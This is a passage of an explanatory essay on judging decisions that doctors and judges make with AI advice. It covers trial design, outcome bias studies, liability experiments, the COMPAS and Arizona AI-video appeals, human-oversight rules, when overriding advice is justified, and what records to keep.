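A hospital deciding whether to buy the software mostly cares about the global effect. A trial that shows the advice for a random half of each doctor's patients can overstate this effect, because every doctor in the trial eventually becomes an experienced user and does worse without the advice than before. If seeing the advice half of the time changes doctors as much as seeing it all the time, the hospital will compare 83% with 76% and find a gain of 7 points, more than twice the global effect.

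A trial can also underestimate the benefit of the advice if doctors apply what they learn from it to all their patients, because the patients treated without advice will then do better too.

The Dane County trial assigned the advice case by case, so scores a judge saw in earlier cases could influence later decisions made without one. The unknown share of harmless defendants still cancels, because it depends on the defendants and not on what the judge has learned. But the remaining difference is the effect of showing one more score to a judge who already sees scores in about half of all cases. An earlier analysis of the trial found no sign that the advice in one case affected later decisions, but Wang and Baiocchi note that its test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

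Other trials are too short to show how the effect of AI advice changes over time. Physicians in ALLIANCE used the software for three cases, so the trial measured something close to an immediate effect, which might differ after a few months of practice. MASAI covered a single round of screening, which the medical news outlet AJMC (2026) lists as one of the trial's limitations because AI's influence on screening could change over time. Virginia judges had the scores for years and seemed to rely on them less over time, a change that a short trial would have missed.

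Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning the advice to doctors or judges instead of to cases. Some doctors would have the advice throughout the trial, some would never have it, and others would start or stop at randomly chosen times. Comparing doctors who have just started with those who have had the advice all along would show the effect of habituation, and comparing those who have just stopped with those who never had it would show any loss of skill. The software must stay the same throughout the trial, which is difficult if its developer updates it every few months. The method also needs many doctors or judges, and a small county may have only two or three judges who hear bail cases.

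## Judging a decision by how it was made

A trial may show that AI advice helps doctors on average, but a patient who was harmed wants to know whether the doctor made a mistake. Even when no one can find out what would have happened under the other choice, a reviewer can still ask whether the doctor decided well with the information available.

Suppose a doctor can treat an infection with either of two drugs that have the same side effects and cost. Drug A cures 90% of patients and drug B cures 60%. The doctor chooses A, and the patient isn't cured. Choosing A was still the better decision, because among 100 such patients A leaves 10 uncured and B leaves 40. If the drugs work independently, B would have cured 6 of the 10 patients A didn't cure, but nobody could have identified those 6 beforehand.

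A decision is right if it fits the facts, and sound if it was reasonable given what the person knew or should have found out. Suppose doctors know that one drug cures 90 patients in 100 and another cures 60. A reviewer who judged only by results would blame 10 in 100 of the doctors who chose the better drug and approve of 60 in 100 of those who chose the worse one. Likewise, following an untested AI system can be unsound even if the patient is cured, and following a well-tested one can be sound even if the patient dies.

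### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how things turned out instead of by what could be known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it in five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In the first, 20 students rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students read two versions of this case at different points in the list, identical except that the operation succeeded in one and the man died in the other.

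The table shows some of the average ratings from this and two later experiments. Higher numbers are better.

| What people rated | Scale | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's decision to operate on the heart | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Doctor's choice between two equally good tests | −3 to 3 | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| Taking an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
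| Taking the certain $200 | −30 to 30 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| Competence of the doctor who chose the heart operation | 0 to 100 | 77.9 | 75.6 |

In the fourth row, the man received $200 either way. The "bad result" was learning that he would have won the $300. Baron and Hershey could test this only with gambles, because in medicine people usually don't know what would have happened with the other choice.

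In another experiment, students said whether they would let a classmate choose cards for them. Red cards won money. In each of two cases, the classmate had drawn one card from a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red and drew one more. Drawing a red card from the mystery deck gave the classmate some reason to stay with it, and drawing a black one gave some reason to switch. The winner had switched after drawing red and the loser after drawing black, so the loser had made the better decision. But 13 students became more willing to trust the winner and only 1 became less willing, while 3 became more willing to trust the loser and 12 became less willing.

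The first experiment was small, and each student saw both versions of a case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died. Neither study included a version without an outcome, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

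Participants in the two studies differed on whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, seven said that outcomes should not count, but these seven showed the bias anyway. In the larger study, most people said that outcomes should count. The 44 who said they should not still gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). The other participants' ratings may partly reflect a different idea of what makes a decision good.

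An outcome can also be fair evidence about a decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the doctor knew. Suppose 80 of 100 doctors choose a sound treatment that fails 10% of the time, and 20 choose an unsound one that fails 40% of the time. Each group will have 8 failures, so a reviewer who knows only that a treatment failed should raise the chance that it was unsound from 20% to 50%. Once the reviewer learns which treatment the doctor chose and why, the failure is no further evidence about the decision. In one experiment, Baron and Hershey tried to rule out this explanation for outcome bias by telling people that the doctor had no further information and did not perform the operation. People still showed a small bias.

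### Negligence and AI advice

Courts already judge doctors mainly by how they acted. To win a negligence case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard is the care a reasonably competent doctor would have given in the same circumstances. The patient whom drug A failed to cure would lose. But patients rarely sue unless something has gone wrong, so jurors nearly always judge a doctor's conduct after hearing about a bad outcome.

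In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how AI advice affects jurors' judgements by asking 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation. When the system recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they showed no similar preference for doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

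In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had people read about a radiologist being sued by a patient for missing a brain bleed on a scan. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI system was involved, 50% when the system had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the system had detected it. The radiologist had made the same mistake each time. Some of the increase is reasonable, since a warning gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But when people also learned how often the system raised false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell to about 49%.

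Participants in these studies read short descriptions, without the expert witnesses, lawyers and discussion of a real trial. If real jurors react similarly, liability could push doctors to make the choice that is easier to defend rather than the one that is better for patients. Suppose a system flags 100 scans, 10 of which show a bleed. A careful radiologist confirms 9 of the bleeds, misses 1, and correctly clears 84 of the 90 healthy patients. Agreeing with every flag would remove the risk of a lawsuit over the missed bleed, but would send those 84 healthy patients, few of whom would sue, for further tests. Telling jurors about false alarms would reduce this pressure, and so would professional guidelines that say when a doctor may reasonably clear a flagged scan.

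### Conditions on a risk score

Judges don't face negligence claims over their sentences, but they have to give reasons, which an appeal court can examine. Eric Loomis appealed over the judge's use of his COMPAS score. He argued that he could not challenge its accuracy because the company kept its method secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the program improperly took his sex into account.

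The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in 2016 but set conditions on the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a score must warn the judge about its limits, including the secret method, the lack of a completed validation study for Wisconsin, and questions raised by studies about whether COMPAS rated too many minority offenders as high-risk.

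These conditions are hard to satisfy together. The score made no difference if the judge's other reasons would have led to the same sentence, and it was decisive if they would not have. The problem remains even when the other evidence would justify either probation or prison. A judge who let the score settle the matter could still give independent reasons for prison, but the score would have determined whether the person went to prison, which the court said it must not do. The conditions make more sense for choices such as how closely to supervise someone on probation, where the court allowed judges to use the scores.

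### The AI video in Arizona

An Arizona appeal court was stricter with another kind of AI material in *State v. Horcasitas*, decided on 30 September 2026. Gabriel Horcasitas fatally shot Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video of an AI-generated likeness of her brother forgiving Horcasitas. According to *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales wrote the words herself and meant the video to sway the judge. The judge said he loved the video, called the forgiveness genuine, and sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years.

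The appeal court upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that the court did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video, but found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented his sister's imagined statements as Pelkey's own. Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so the court reviewed the case only for fundamental error, a harder test for a defendant to meet. The court could not determine precisely how the video had affected the sentence, but it found that the judge had relied on the video and that this made the sentencing unfair.

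Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the prosecution asked for nine years and the defence for seven, and that the maximum was ten and a half. The judge imposed the maximum, so the video either lengthened the sentence or did not change it. If the judge would otherwise have agreed with the defence, the video added three and a half years. That would be a strange result for a message of forgiveness, though the video may also have made the loss of Pelkey more vivid.

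Wales thinks the judge's remark about loving the video gives the wrong impression. She told Gault that the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, but according to Bot Mutiny, the excerpt of his remarks in the court's opinion refers to it several times. The same judge is due to resentence Horcasitas, and Wales is prepared to read out the script herself. Neither another sentence of ten and a half years nor a shorter one would prove whether the video affected the first. The judge might repeat the sentence because he is reluctant to change his mind, or shorten it in response to the appeal court's criticism.

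The video was not AI advice, since it did not recommend a sentence. But the case shows that a court can reject how a judge reached a sentence without deciding that the sentence was too long. It also suggests that a warning is not always enough. In Wisconsin, a written warning was enough to let judges see a score with known weaknesses. The Pelkey video included a statement that it was made with AI, but the Arizona court held that no disclaimer could cure the error, because the video also purported to represent him truly.

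### What a human check can catch

Lawmakers often try to guard against AI errors by requiring a person to oversee the system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for over-reliance, and disregard or reverse the output. These include systems that help judges apply the law to a case, as well as many medical devices. For courts, the duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for medical devices. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) also make human oversight a principle, and say AI should assist judges without replacing their judgement.

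The power to reject advice is useful only to someone who can tell when to use it. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time, with no visible sign of which answers are wrong. For every 100 answers, an overseer who rejects 30% at random will keep 49 right ones and correct 9 wrong ones, which lowers accuracy from 70% to 58%.

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a better reason to override a prediction. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should reject the prediction even if the formula is usually more accurate than people.

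Most facts that a doctor notices are less decisive than a broken leg. Suppose a system gives the right advice for 900 of 1,000 patients, and an unusual symptom appears in 4% of those 900 but in 20% of the other 100. Although the symptom is five times as common when the advice is wrong, it appears in 36 patients for whom the advice is right and only 20 for whom it is wrong. A doctor who overrode the advice for all 56 would correct 20 errors and make 36 new ones. Overriding the advice could still be worthwhile if wrongly following it did at least twice as much harm as wrongly overriding it.

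Without known outcomes, a doctor can't learn these percentages from experience. The best reasons for overriding advice are therefore ones the doctor can check without knowing the outcome. For example, the system may have used another patient's blood test or recommended a drug the patient is allergic to. The patient may also be very different from the people the developers tested the system on. That doesn't show the advice is wrong, but it removes much of the reason for trusting it, so the doctor should look for other evidence.

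A judge can also reject a recommendation because it leaves out something the law treats as relevant, or because it gives too much weight to deterrence. The judge can explain either reason to an appeal court, even if nobody can prove that the resulting sentence is correct. A vague feeling that the advice is wrong is a much weaker reason, unless there is evidence that the judge's feelings tend to identify errors. In the American bail study, most judges' overrides were no better than random.

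### Careful decisions that are wrong

A whole profession can reason carefully and still be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors often gave drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die. But in 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported that patients who took two of the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo. Someone reviewing the earlier prescriptions one by one would probably have approved most of them, because the theory behind them was reasonable.

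This is a good reason to study outcomes over many cases and to change the standard of care when they reveal a mistake, but not to blame a doctor who prescribed the drugs before anyone had that evidence. Courts can sometimes correct a professional standard too. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, although eye doctors did not routinely give it to people under 40.

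Sentencing is harder to correct, because neither trials nor consistency tests can show that judges as a group are too harsh.

Written reasons may also fail to describe how someone decided. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. A doctor or judge could also sincerely give reasons that were not behind the decision. When Loomis challenged his sentence, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. That may well be true, but he had already seen the score, so neither he nor anyone else could check.

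Even incomplete reasons are useful, because they can reveal a factual error or an improper consideration. But a candid judge exposes more of his reasoning to criticism than a guarded one. The Arizona judge's praise for the video helped persuade the appeal court that he had relied on it. If he had been just as moved but had said nothing, Horcasitas would have had a much weaker case.

### What to write down

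Doctors and judges could make their decisions easier to review by keeping records as they go, instead of explaining themselves afterwards.

| What to record | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| The person's own view, and how sure they are, before seeing the advice | Whether they changed their mind after seeing it |
| The advice, the version of the system and the facts it used | Whether the facts were correct, and whether the system gives the same answer again |
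| The final decision, with the reason for following or rejecting the advice | Whether the reason was relevant and the file supports it |
| What the person could not check | Whether they relied on the advice more than was reasonable |
| Any later result that would count against the decision | Whether someone chose the test only after seeing the outcome |

The first item is the most valuable because nobody can recover it later. Suppose a doctor's final decisions match the AI's advice in 190 of 200 cases. If the doctor's view before seeing the advice already matched it in 188 of them, the advice changed very little. If that first view matched in only 120, the doctor must have switched to the AI's answer at least 70 times. The final decisions look the same in both situations. If test results later become available, a reviewer can also count how many of those switches corrected a mistake and how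 many introduced one.

Recording a first view takes time, which emergency doctors may not have, so a hospital might ask for it in only one case in ten, picked at random. Recording a view could also change the decision, because people may be less willing to give up an answer they have committed to. Doctors may worry that a patient's lawyer will use the record to show that the doctor had the right answer and then changed it on the software's advice. If so, they may write something vague or look at the advice first. A hospital would get more honest records if the software showed its advice only after the doctor had entered a view, and if managers did not punish doctors for changing their minds.

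A judge could similarly note a provisional sentence before opening a sentencing program's recommendation. If the Arizona judge had written down nine years just before the video and then imposed ten and a half, the appeal court would have had direct evidence of the change. It still could not have been certain that the video was the cause, because the judge might have had another reason. Some defendants would also object to a judge writing down a number before the hearing was over, so the judge would have to be willing to change it.
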